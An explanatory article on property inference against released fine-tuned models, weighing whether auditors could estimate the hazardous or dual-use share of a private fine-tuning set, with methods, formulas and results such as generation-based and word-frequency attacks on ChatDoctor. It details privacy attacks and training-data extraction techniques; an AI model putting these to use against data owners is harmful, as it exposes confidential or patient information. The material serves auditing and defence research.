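# Inferring from a Released Fine-Tuned Model Whether It Was Trained on Hazardous Data, and What That Means for Disclosure

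## Fine-tuned models, their training data, and what property inference is

Fine-tuning means taking a base model, an AI model already trained on a large general collection of text or images, and training it further on a fine-tuning set, a smaller collection chosen for a particular job. Developers often publish the fine-tuned model but keep the fine-tuning set private. Property inference means using the fine-tuned model to estimate a fact about the fine-tuning set as a whole, such as the share of records of a certain kind.

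Researchers developed these techniques on fairly low-stakes questions, such as the balance of men and women in a set of face photographs. The same techniques might be used to estimate how much of a fine-tuning set is hazardous or dual-use. Hazardous data are records whose content would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent, or which are illegal to hold, such as images of child sexual abuse. Dual-use data, such as parts of virology, have legitimate uses but could help someone cause serious harm. The hazardous proportion of a fine-tuning set is the share of its records that a stated labelling rule marks as hazardous or dual-use. An outsider who could estimate this proportion from the released model alone would not have to rely on the developer's cooperation or honesty.

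### What fine-tuning changes, and what developers release

The medical chatbot described in *ChatDoctor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a convenient running example. The researchers started from LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta had trained on a trillion tokens, or word fragments. It has seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. They first fine-tuned it on 52,000 instruction-following examples from Stanford's Alpaca project, to give it basic conversational skills, and then on 100,000 patient-doctor dialogues from the consultation website HealthCareMagic. The medical stage went through the data three times and took three hours on six A100 GPUs, which is a small enough job that one person with rented hardware could repeat it with a very different dataset.

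During training, a program feeds the model an example, measures the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and shifts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. These shifts add up over the fine-tuning set, and subtracting the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's gives their total, called the weight difference. The weight difference also depends on the learning rate, the order of the examples and random choices during training, so it is far from a direct record of the data. For ChatDoctor, subtracting LLaMA's parameters would give the combined changes from the Alpaca and medical stages, so even a perfect reading of the difference would reflect two datasets.

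What an investigator has to work with depends on the form of the release. Some developers publish the full weights, and anyone who has the same base model can then do the subtraction. Others publish only an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid storing a complete copy of a huge model for every task. They keep each weight matrix W₀ of the base model fixed and add a correction to it:

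W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B. Because B starts at zero, the adapter changes nothing before training, and any change BA makes afterward comes from the fine-tuning.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width. A square matrix of that width has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries, while its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4, adapted only some of the matrices, and cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files of that size are easy to share, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of adapters publicly available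 on Civitai and Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads an adapter has the weight difference without needing to subtract the base model's weights.

A learned prompt is even smaller. The developer leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains an extra piece of input that steers the model. For text, this is a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the user's words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) calculated that a five-token prompt needs 20,480 parameters, compared with 11 billion for a fine-tuned copy of the model they used. For images, the extra input can be a border of coloured pixels around the picture. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023) trained borders with 69,840 parameters, 0.08% of the 86,567,656 in the model. They found that even these borders leaked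 information about the data used to train them.

Finally, a developer may release no files and offer only an interface, through which outsiders send inputs and read outputs. This is black-box access; having the model's parameters is white-box access. Parameters contain more information than outputs, but this helps less than it might seem to because attackers may not know how to extract it. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents a black-box attack on classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) that beat the best known white-box attack in most of the settings tested.

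Developers usually keep the fine-tuning set private because a good dataset is expensive to collect and gives its owner a commercial edge. The data can also reveal things about the owner. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a company's typical customer profile and the fraction of a hospital's patients who have HIV. A developer who had trained on hazardous data would have a further reason not to disclose it, and could not lawfully publish the set if it contained illegal images. ChatDoctor is an exception. Li and colleagues published the dialogues, the code and the weights, which makes the model useful for research on property inference because anyone can check an estimate against the real data.

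### Four questions about one medical chatbot

Suppose, though, that the dialogues had stayed private. Researchers have developed four kinds of technique for learning something about them from the model.

| Technique | Question it answers | What the investigator needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Did the developer train on this particular dialogue? | The dialogue |
| Data extraction | Which dialogues will the model reproduce word for word? | Prompts that might draw them out |
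| Dataset inference | Did the developer train on the HealthCareMagic collection? | A sample of the collection, and usually similar text that was certainly not in training |
| Property inference | What share of the dialogues concern a mental disorder? | A rule for recognising such a dialogue, and for many methods a supply of comparable dialogues |

Huang and colleagues trained their target models on 50,000 ChatDoctor dialogues that they had labelled, and by their labels the answer to the last question is 5.10%. An investigator could infer that figure without identifying any patient or recovering any sentence from the dialogues.

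Membership inference exploits the fact that models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on. It has mostly failed on large base models. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) re-examined a method that had scored close to 0.7 on Wikipedia text. The score is the chance that a random training passage ranks above a random outside passage, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The outside passages in that test were all newer than the training passages. When the researchers drew both kinds from the same period, the score fell to about 0.5, because the method had been detecting the passages' dates. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuned models are more exposed because their training sets are far smaller and the model often sees each record several times. Membership inference is still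 poorly suited to detecting hazardous training data, because the investigator must already hold the suspect record, which is a crime for some material, and a positive result shows that one record was present but not what proportion of the data was hazardous.

Data extraction gives more vivid evidence. The early language model GPT-2 could reproduce passages of its training text verbatim. If a fine-tuned model reproduced a hazardous document word for word, that would be strong evidence that it was fine-tuned on the document, unless the base model could do the same. But extracted samples are a poor basis for estimating what proportion of the training data is hazardous. Huang and colleagues point out that these samples are typically biased, since they are the records the model memorised.

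Dataset inference combines many weak membership signals across a whole collection. Maini and colleagues compare the suspect texts with private texts of the same kind, such as an author's unpublished drafts, and run a statistical test on the difference. With 1,000 passages, they could tell training text from held-out text in every part of the public corpus they tried, with no false alarms, though at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. The original procedure requires the model's probabilities, but *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) uses only the output text. Dataset inference works well for testing whether a model was trained on a known collection, such as a hazardous dataset already in circulation, but it can't be used when the developer assembled the material privately and no outsider has a copy.

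Property inference is the only one of these techniques that tests for a kind of record, so it is the only one that could detect hazardous data nobody else has seen. This also makes it hard to define, because a model is supposed to learn statistical regularities from its data. A medical chatbot that knows medicine has leaked nothing. Suri and Evans (2021) address this problem with a formal definition in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*. They prefer the name "distribution inference", partly because older papers sometimes used "attribute inference", which also covers guessing a missing detail of one person's record. Property inference is usually called an attack when the data's owner did not mean to reveal the inferred fact.

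Differential privacy, the standard privacy protection, does little against property inference because property inference concerns the whole training set. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, typically by adding noise during training. Removing one dialogue about depression from ChatDoctor's data would barely change the proportion of such dialogues, so limiting the effect of single records doesn't hide that proportion.

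### Shadow models and meta-classifiers

Most property inference methods learn from examples. The investigator cannot see the target's fine-tuning set, but can train other models, called shadow models, on data of known composition and study how composition affects them. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) used shadow models to detect individual records, on the rationale that similar models trained on similar data behave similarly.

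For the medical chatbot the work would go roughly like this. The investigator gathers other patient-doctor dialogues, labels each one as concerning a mental disorder or not, and assembles many training sets in which the share of such dialogues is, say, 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on each set, with several runs per setting because two runs on equal mixtures still differ. Next they turn every shadow model into a list of numbers, its features. These may come from its weights or from its behaviour; Huang and colleagues used the frequency of selected words in the text it writes. The investigator then trains a second and much simpler model, the meta-classifier, to predict the known proportion from the features. Given the features of the target, it returns an estimate. (The name dates from work that sought yes-or-no answers, but the output can be a number.)

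The attack depends on the shadow models resembling the target. Huang and colleagues assumed an investigator who knows the base model, the fine-tuning method, the instruction template and the size of the dataset, and who has other dialogues that differ from the target's only in how common the property is. An outsider looking at an anonymous upload may know only the base model and have to guess the rest. Wu and colleagues relaxed one such assumption. They noticed that earlier experiments had used the same number of training records for shadows and targets, which no real investigator could count on, so they varied the number.

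Shadow models are even harder to use when the property is hazardous data, because training them to a known hazardous proportion requires a stock of hazardous records, and the finished models may themselves be dangerous or illegal. Researchers therefore often study a harmless proxy property, and their results apply to hazardous data only to the extent that the two properties affect a model in similar ways. Researchers can also avoid shadow models by generating many samples from the target model, labeling them, and counting how many are hazardous. This requires only a classifier for the samples, but it assumes that the model's output has roughly the same mix as its training data.

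### From speech recognisers to language models

Property inference predates the current generation of AI. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) trained speech recognisers on recordings of people with and without Indian accents, then built a meta-classifier to infer from each recogniser's parameters which kind of recording it had been trained on. The first version found 91% of the Indian-accent entries with a precision of 0.75, meaning that about a quarter of its "Indian" verdicts were wrong. Restricting it to the five most informative speech sounds raised the precision to 0.95. They did the same with 70 classifiers of internet traffic, half trained on web traffic going only to Google's search engine and half on web traffic that included none of it. They acknowledged that these were easy cases, with deliberately lopsided training sets. Distinguishing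 all from none is much easier than detecting a few per cent of something in a mixed collection.

Neural networks were harder to attack because the neurons within a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them doesn't change what the network computes, so two networks that learned the same thing may list their weights quite differently, and a meta-classifier that reads the weights in the order given has trouble finding any pattern. Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*, dealt with this by sorting the neurons or by treating each layer as an unordered set. The second approach extracted the most information, according to Ganju's master's thesis on the same problem, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018). Generative models, which produce new samples, can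 be attacked without access to their weights. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) collected images from face generators and used a gender classifier to estimate the share of men in the training photographs. Their estimates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Work on learned prompts followed in 2023 and on fine-tuned language models in 2025, when Huang and colleagues reported successful attacks on models trained with the ChatDoctor dialogues.

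### Who would want to know

Nearly all of this literature treats the investigator as an attacker, such as a competitor after trade secrets or someone prying into a hospital's patient population. But several parties would have legitimate reasons to run the same procedure. A site that hosts thousands of adapters cannot inspect the data behind them and might want to know which uploads to examine more closely. A regulator might want to check a developer's statement about its training data. A company building a product on another developer's fine-tuned model might want to check it because the product inherits whatever the model learned. Child-protection bodies perhaps have the clearest need, since they want to find image adapters trained on abuse material and cannot realistically ask uploaders for the training set.

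Zhou and colleagues suggested that their attack could also serve as a fairness audit, to check whether a model's training data was biased. Unlike an attacker, an auditor has authority to run the test and sometimes has more access to the model. In the copyright disputes that Maini and colleagues consider, an arbiter such as a law-enforcement agency runs the test and can obtain measurements from the model that the provider withholds from ordinary users. A regulator investigating hazardous data could have the same authority and access, unlike a volunteer moderator on a hosting site.

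The procedure for inferring disease rates in fine-tuning data is the same as for inferring the proportion of hazardous data, so the countermeasures are the same too. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) treats alignment, the training that shapes how a model responds, as a way to protect confidential facts about fine-tuning data. A hospital has good reason to welcome this defence, but if it works for disease rates, it may also work for hazardous proportions. A developer who wanted to conceal hazardous training data could then adopt it and cite patient privacy as the reason.

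## Stating the property precisely enough to test

"Trained on hazardous data" could mean that the fine-tuning set contained at least one hazardous record, a particular proportion of them, or a proportion above some limit. The relevant meaning depends on who is asking. A child-protection body mainly needs to know whether any abuse images were present, since even one is illegal. A hosting site could reasonably set a limit, and a regulator checking a developer's claim that 2% of its data concerned pathogens would want an estimate of the proportion.

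All three questions concern the same quantity. For a fine-tuning set S of n records, Huang and colleagues define it as

r(P, S) = (1/n) Σ P(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Each record pairs an input x, such as a patient's message, with the desired output y, such as the doctor's reply. The labelling rule P gives 1 if the record has the property and 0 if it doesn't, so r is the number of ones divided by n. Some hazardous data were present if r is above zero, and a limit is some other number to compare r with.

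Because r counts records, it depends on how the developer divided the data. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 10,000 exchanges of 100 words each and 100 laboratory protocols of 5,000 words each. The protocols make up about 1% of the records but a third of the words. The investigator also has to decide how to treat unclear records. Huang and colleagues discarded dialogues in which the patient's gender was ambiguous, which is reasonable for gender, but with hazardous data the unclear records may be the ones that matter most. If 50 records in 1,000 are plainly hazardous and another 200 are unclear, the hazardous proportion is between 5% and 25%. Dropping the unclear records gives a single figure of 6.25%, which hides that uncertainty.

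### What a random sample of the data could establish

Even someone who could read the data could have trouble answering these questions. Suppose a developer lets an inspector draw 300 records at random, and the inspector labels each one perfectly. If 1% of all the records are hazardous, the inspector has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. If only 0.1% are hazardous, that chance falls to about one in four.

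Telling two similar proportions apart takes far more records. To distinguish p from a larger proportion q, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the inspector needs roughly

n = [1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal curve. For 5% and 6%, this gives about 5,600.

| What the inspector wants to do | Random records needed |
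|---|---|
| See at least one hazardous record, if 1% are hazardous | 300 |
| See at least one, if 0.1% are hazardous | 3,000 |
| Find the only hazardous record among 50,000 | 47,500 |
| Tell 5% from 10% | 290 |
| Tell 5% from 6% | 5,600 |
| Estimate a proportion near 5% to within one percentage point | 1,800 |

(The inspector succeeds 95% of the time in each row.)

The third row is a problem for any claim that a fine-tuning set contained no hazardous data. Unless the inspector reads nearly all of the set, they can only say that the hazardous proportion is probably below some figure, so anyone reporting a test for presence should give the smallest proportion the test could detect.

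These numbers aren't strict limits, because the model was trained on every record and could in principle carry more information about the proportion than a sample of 300 does. In practice, most attacks have recovered much less.

### The two-distribution game and leaked records

Suri and Evans define the problem as a game between a trainer and an adversary. Both know a public distribution D, such as patient-doctor dialogues in general, and two ways of altering its mix, G₀ and G₁. One might make 5% of the dialogues concern a mental disorder and the other 10%. The trainer flips a coin to choose between them, trains a model on data drawn from the altered distribution, and gives the model to the adversary, who guesses which alteration was used. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often they guess G₁ when the trainer used G₁ and how often they guess G₁ when the trainer used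 G₀. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always guessing correctly.

To set up the game, the investigator has to specify what the innocent alternative would look like, which is easy to get wrong. Ganju and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy in telling models trained on census records that were 38% women from models trained on records that were 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced that figure under the original conditions, but accuracy fell to 62% when they removed the overlap between the adversary's data and the trainer's and kept training set size and the balance of the task's labels equal. Most of the original success had come from some other difference between the training sets. Similarly, an investigator who compared models trained on hazardous virology with models trained on recipes would probably end up with a test that detects any virology training, hazardous or not.

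The game concerns the proportion in the distribution that the trainer drew from, whereas r(P, S) is the proportion in the records actually drawn. With 50,000 records and a proportion of 5%, the two will rarely differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. The difference can matter when the proportion is close to zero, since a developer could draw from a source that contains a few hazardous records and happen to get none.

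To compare attacks across different pairs of proportions, Suri and Evans convert accuracy into an equivalent number of leaked records. If an attack tells proportion α₀ from α₁ with accuracy ω, then

n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(α_min/α_max, (1 − α_max)/(1 − α_min)))

where α_min and α_max are the smaller and larger of the two proportions. At 95% accuracy, telling 50% from 100% is worth about 3 records and telling 50% from 52% about 42.

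Suri and Evans derived the formula by proving an upper limit on the accuracy anyone could reach with n records, then solving for n. The limit is loose because the proof assumes that every record supplies as much evidence for the right answer as any single record could. In reality, some records point the wrong way and much of the evidence cancels. To distinguish 5% from 6% with 95% accuracy, the formula gives 157 records, while the sampling calculation above gives 5,600. Someone with 157 real records would be right only about 60% of the time. The measure is useful for ranking attacks, but not for estimating how many records an inspector would have to read.

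Suri and Evans have a second formula for attacks that estimate the proportion directly, and this one can be taken literally:

n_leaked = α(1 − α)/ω

Here α is the true proportion and ω is the average squared error of the estimate. The formula is the textbook one for the error of a sample proportion, rearranged to give the sample size. An attack that typically misses by one percentage point when the true proportion is 5% is as accurate as a random sample of 0.0475/0.0001, or 475, records.

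By these measures most of the early attacks were weak. Suri and Evans attacked classifiers trained on census records, celebrity photographs and X-rays of children's hands. Guessing between two proportions was typically worth 0.1 to 0.3 records on the census records and photographs, and about 6 on the X-rays. Direct estimates were worth 5 to 11 records, and 269 on the X-rays, a difference they could not explain. With the stronger attacks that Suri and colleagues tested later, guessing between two proportions was worth two to four records in most settings. Image generators seem to reveal more. Zhou and colleagues reported an average error of 2.4 percentage points for face generators, which would be worth up to about 430 records. That is enough to tell 5% from 10%, but far from enough to tell 5% from 6%.

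### Testing whether any were present

Most property inference research has looked at properties shared by at least a tenth of the training set. *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied rare ones. Its two hypotheses are that the proportion of the training set with the property is zero and that it is above zero.

They started with a few example images of the thing they were looking for, such as one model of car, and generated about 10,000 images from the target model. A separate network turned every image into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same kind of car had similar lists. For each example, the researchers added up its similarity to the few generated images that matched it best, after correcting for images that look similar to everything. They then compared the total with a cut-off learned from shadow models. Using only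 the best matches makes sense for a rare property, because it will affect only a few of the model's outputs. Simply counting the generated images that showed the target did worse, by 0.18 on average for cars. (The score is AUROC, the same ranking measure as in the Wikipedia membership test, where 0.5 is guessing.)

The results varied greatly with the property. For car models the AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97, even though no car model made up more than 0.1% of the training images. For the faces of particular people it was 0.62 to 0.64. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the researchers detected 17% to 89% of the car models, depending on the generator, but only 2% to 4% of the people. Finer distinctions were also harder. On one generator the AUROC was 0.95 for bird species and 0.67 for dog breeds, which look more alike.

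Wang and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and scored 0.75 at detecting whether its training data included a given artist's work. I would give this result less weight than the others. They chose artists whose style the model already reproduced when given their names, and in place of work by absent artists they used photographs that software had restyled as oil paintings. Some of the score may come from the difference between real and imitation paintings.

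Hazardous data would be harder to detect than a car. The method needs examples of one specific thing, and "hazardous" covers many. An investigator who tested for 100 separate hazards, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm on a model trained on no hazardous data, if the errors were independent. The difference between a hazardous protocol and an ordinary one from the same laboratory is also probably subtle, like the difference between two breeds of dog.

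### Deciding which records are hazardous

All of this assumes that the labelling rule P is already settled. That assumption is fairly safe when the property is whether a dialogue concerns a mental disorder. But for hazardous data, defining P is the hardest part of the problem, as even ordinary records show.

The share of a dataset that counts as hazardous can depend heavily on the rule used to filter it. A passage from a microbiology textbook may mention pathogens, toxins and culture media without helping anyone cause serious harm. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had to separate such text from riskier material when they filtered a language model's training data. They built their filter around WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology and bioterrorism. Experts wrote the questions to measure knowledge close to biological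 weapons without being dangerous themselves. A language model drew up a list of keywords from related documents, and the simplest filter removed any document with at least two of them. In the last stage of training data, which was rich in specialist text, that filter removed 9.36% of the documents. When a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents, only 4.96% of the same data was removed. Even the lower figure is a share of documents *near* a hazardous topic, since the researchers deliberately filtered too much rather than too little.

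A virology methods paper is harder to classify, because the same technique may serve both vaccine research and the design of a more dangerous virus. One WMDP-Bio example question is about the difficulty of building a genetic system for large viruses such as SARS-CoV-2, so a rule based on that benchmark would probably flag a paper on the subject. The National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can feasibly identify in advance the particular data points whose removal would block risky predictions and leave the related beneficial ones intact.

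Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose grading types of data instead. Their Biosecurity Data Levels run from 0 to 4:

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Most biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Viral genome sequences |
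| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Measurements of binding to different animals' tissues |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or drug resistance in virus families likely to infect humans | Transmission rates linked to viral variants |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in families likely to cause human pandemics | Sequences of variants shown to have those enhancements |

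Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. But Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers supported data controls in general, and present the levels as a first attempt at designing such controls.

The levels are not yet precise enough for two people to label the same data and get the same answer. They cover sequences, structures and experimental measurements, so it isn't clear where the text of a methods paper would fall, although a table of results attached to it might be BDL-3. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American policy as too vague because it asks scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but their own definitions use the same phrase. They acknowledge that the levels need objective rules that name the viral families, data types and quantities, and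 they want an independent board to write those rules. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, so a rule that flagged "restricted data" could give different answers in different years. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or something broader.

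A scheme from computer security comes closer to a usable rule. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of material about a software flaw. An analysis explains the flaw, a proof of concept shows that someone can trigger it, and an exploit uses it to achieve something, such as taking over a server. For one flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, the proof of concept only crashes the program, while a public exploit gives an attacker remote control. The flaw is equally severe in all three, so a rule that flagged every report of a severe flaw would flag a lot of routine defensive work.

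Saebo and colleagues therefore graded proofs of concept from 1 to 4 by how little work remains before someone could misuse them, and treated levels 3 and 4 as risky. They then gave AI models the proofs and asked them to write working exploits. With level 4 proofs, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27. With level 3 proofs, they rose from 14 to 17 out of 24, so the scale seems to measure real help. But the three experts who assigned the levels gave the same grade in only 52.5% of comparisons, and agreed on whether a proof was risky in 82.4%. Proofs of concept are borderline by nature, and experts would agree more often on a typical fine-tuning set. But for a set made up of such proofs, this much disagreement makes the difference between 5% and 6% meaningless.

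Human raters agreed more closely in *BioDisclose* (2026), which uses a four-level scale for how much restricted biomedical detail a model's answer gives away. Their kappa was 0.932, where 1 is complete agreement. An automated grader caught 91.1% of the answers in the top two levels. The most consequential mistakes involved answers just below those levels, which were full of advanced terminology but gave no real help.

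Nobody will label 50,000 records by hand, so automated graders will do most of this work, and their mistakes matter most when hazardous records are rare. Suppose a grader catches 91% of hazardous records and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On a set that is 1% hazardous it will flag 2.9%. An investigator who knows both error rates can correct for this:

r = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

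But if the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the same 2.9% is consistent with a hazardous proportion of 2.1% or of zero. Labelling more records doesn't reduce this kind of error.

### Data, capability and intent

Developers commonly teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on such requests, each paired with a safe reply. The whole fine-tuning set counts as hazardous if P is applied only to the requests, and none of it does if P is applied only to the replies. The second result fits the definition better, because a question about making a nerve agent gives little help to anyone who wants to make one.

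The model may still retain traces of the questions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned some models to predict only the doctor's reply and others to predict the patient's message as well. Using the second method on refusal data would teach a model to write dangerous questions, and an investigator who sampled its output for hazardous topics could easily mistake a safety measure for a threat. The labelling rule therefore has to specify which part of the record it applies to, and it would be sensible to report requests and replies separately.

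Some safety training uses text that would count as hazardous under any rule. O'Brien and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with a method called circuit breaking. It preserves the model's internal activity on a set of harmless text and pushes its activity on a set of harmful text away from the original pattern, so that the model can no longer use its hazardous knowledge. An investigator could correctly report that such an adapter came from a fine-tuning set with a high proportion of hazardous text, but would be wrong to conclude that the developer meant harm or that the adapter made the model more dangerous.

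A finding about r(P, S) concerns only the data. Someone has to test the model to learn what it can do, and look at documents and conduct to learn what the developer intended. Testing is especially important because Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that keeping data out of training doesn't reliably keep out the capability. The Biosecurity Data Levels blur the separation between data and capability, because they grade data by what a model is likely to learn from them. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important, but they note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that assumption fails, the levels will have to change, and so will every proportion calculated from them.

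For a model fine-tuned on security reports, a claim precise enough to test might be that at least 5% of the training records, counting each once, have a reply that a majority of three reviewers rate at level 3 or 4 on the scale of Saebo and colleagues. The alternative would be that the model was trained on a set of the same size and subject matter in which fewer than 1% of records have such a reply.

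## Estimating the proportion from what the model writes

The most direct way to estimate what proportion of the fine-tuning set has a property is to have the model write a few thousand texts and count how many have it. Huang and colleagues tested this method on language models with PropInfer, a benchmark they presented at NeurIPS 2025. They also tested a method that infers the proportion from how often the model uses certain words.

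### Generating, labelling and averaging

The first method, the generation-based attack, requires only black-box access. The investigator begins with a few prompts that match the subject of the fine-tuning set but don't mention the property. In one prompt for ChatDoctor, the researchers told the model to complete a sentence that began "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." They placed this opening where the model's reply would normally start, so the model continued writing as the patient.

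The investigator then generates many texts from each prompt, and a labeller marks each one as having the property, lacking it, or unclear. The estimate for prompt t is

r̂ₜ = (texts with the property) / (texts with a clear label)

and the final estimate is the average of r̂ₜ over the prompts. Huang and colleagues used three prompts, 2,000 texts per prompt, and the AI model GPT-4o as the labeller.

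The number of texts and the labelling don't seem to have limited the accuracy much. For patient gender, 1,000 texts brought the average error below four percentage points on every base model tested, and 500 texts brought it below two on one of them. People who checked samples of GPT-4o's labels agreed with all 100 gender labels and 97% of the 200 diagnosis labels. The method's main weakness is its assumption that the proportions in a model's output match those in its training data.

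### Learning from word frequencies

The word-frequency attack avoids that assumption by using shadow models and a meta-classifier.

For gender, the researchers set aside 14,791 dialogues that no target model had trained on. They used these to build fine-tuning sets with seven proportions of women, from 20% to 80%, and trained five or six shadow models at each proportion. Each shadow model wrote about 100,000 texts per prompt, and they recorded what share of the texts contained each word. They gave the meta-classifier only the words whose frequencies best tracked the proportion of women.

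This method takes far more work than the first. Thirty-five shadow models with three prompts each must generate more than ten million texts. Huang and colleagues needed two to five hours on one GPU for every 100,000 texts, so generating them all would take about 200 to 500 hours. They did not try the method on medical diagnoses because it is hard to assemble suitable comparison dialogues for several properties at once.

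### Training on the answers or on the full text

Both methods depend on which part of each record the developer trained on. A chatbot that only answers questions needs to learn only the doctor's side of the dialogue, so the developer may train it to minimise

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the patient's message and yᵢ is the i-th token of the reply. The patient's message influences each prediction, but training never rewards the model for predicting the message itself. Alternatively, the developer can join the message and the reply into one sequence t and train on all of it:

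−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

This version suits a tool that helps both patients and doctors write, and it teaches the model what patients tend to write about. Huang and colleagues call the first version Q&A mode and the second chat-completion mode.

Gender is a good property for comparing them because it usually appears in the patient's message and less often in the reply. The researchers built nine fine-tuning sets of 6,500 dialogues, three each with 30%, 50% and 70% women. They trained three base models on every set in both modes. Two of these, Llama-1 and Pythia, predate the ChatDoctor dataset and so can't have seen it earlier; the third was the newer Llama-3. Averaging Huang and colleagues' errors over the three proportions gives these figures, in percentage points:

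| Base model | Full text, generation | Full text, word frequency | Answers only, generation | Answers only, word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Both methods worked well after full-text training, and the one that needed less compute worked slightly better. After answers-only training, the generation-based attack did worse than always answering 50%. The Llama-1 results suggest that the attack was mostly measuring how often the base model already wrote about women, which answers-only training had barely changed. When the true proportion of women was 30%, the attack missed by 36.5 points, which means it estimated about 66%. Before any training on the dialogues, 64% of the patients Llama-1 wrote about were women.

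Word frequencies did better because the replies contain traces of the questions. For Llama-1, the most informative words included "ovaries" and "spotting". For Llama-3, they included "cigarette", "smoke" and "quit", which became more common as the share of men rose, perhaps because the doctors in this collection told more men to stop smoking. Clues like these could mislead an investigator whose comparison dialogues came from another source. The best number of words to use also varied, from fewer than five for Llama-1 to about 70 for Pythia, and an investigator with a single unknown model has no known answer to check the choice against.

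Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of guessing the base model wrongly. They trained shadow models from Llama-3 and used them on targets built from Llama-1. The mismatch made little difference after full-text training. After answers-only training, the errors at true proportions of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to about 20, the same error as answering 50% every time.

Answers-only training is the usual practice for chatbots, according to *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026). But it doesn't completely hide the questions. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted openly released models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models wrote questions, many of them nearly identical to questions in their training data. One model reproduced some training questions word for word even though it was trained with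 reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and doesn't directly train the model to predict questions.

This approach usually requires downloading the model, because the provider controls the markers in an ordinary interface. Like other forms of data extraction, the approach also gives a biased sample. Barbero and colleagues found that a model was much more likely to reproduce a question if it appeared in several versions, or if similar text had appeared earlier in training.

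### Comparing with the model before fine-tuning

For the medical diagnoses, Huang and colleagues trained on all 50,000 labelled dialogues and also ran the generation-based attack on each base model before fine-tuning. These are the errors in percentage points, with the three figures in each cell for Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3 in that order:

| Diagnosis (true share) | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | Full text |
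|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorder (5.10%) | 3.5 / 1.8 / 3.5 | 2.6 / 1.8 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.9 / 0.6 |
| Digestive disorder (12.68%) | 4.2 / 9.6 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 3.7 / 1.8 | 1.4 / 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Childbirth (10.6%) | 9.9 / 9.9 / 10.3 | 8.0 / 7.6 / 7.7 | 7.0 / 6.2 / 4.6 |

Training only on the answers hid the diagnoses less than it hid gender, probably because a doctor's reply to someone with stomach pain is also about stomach pain.

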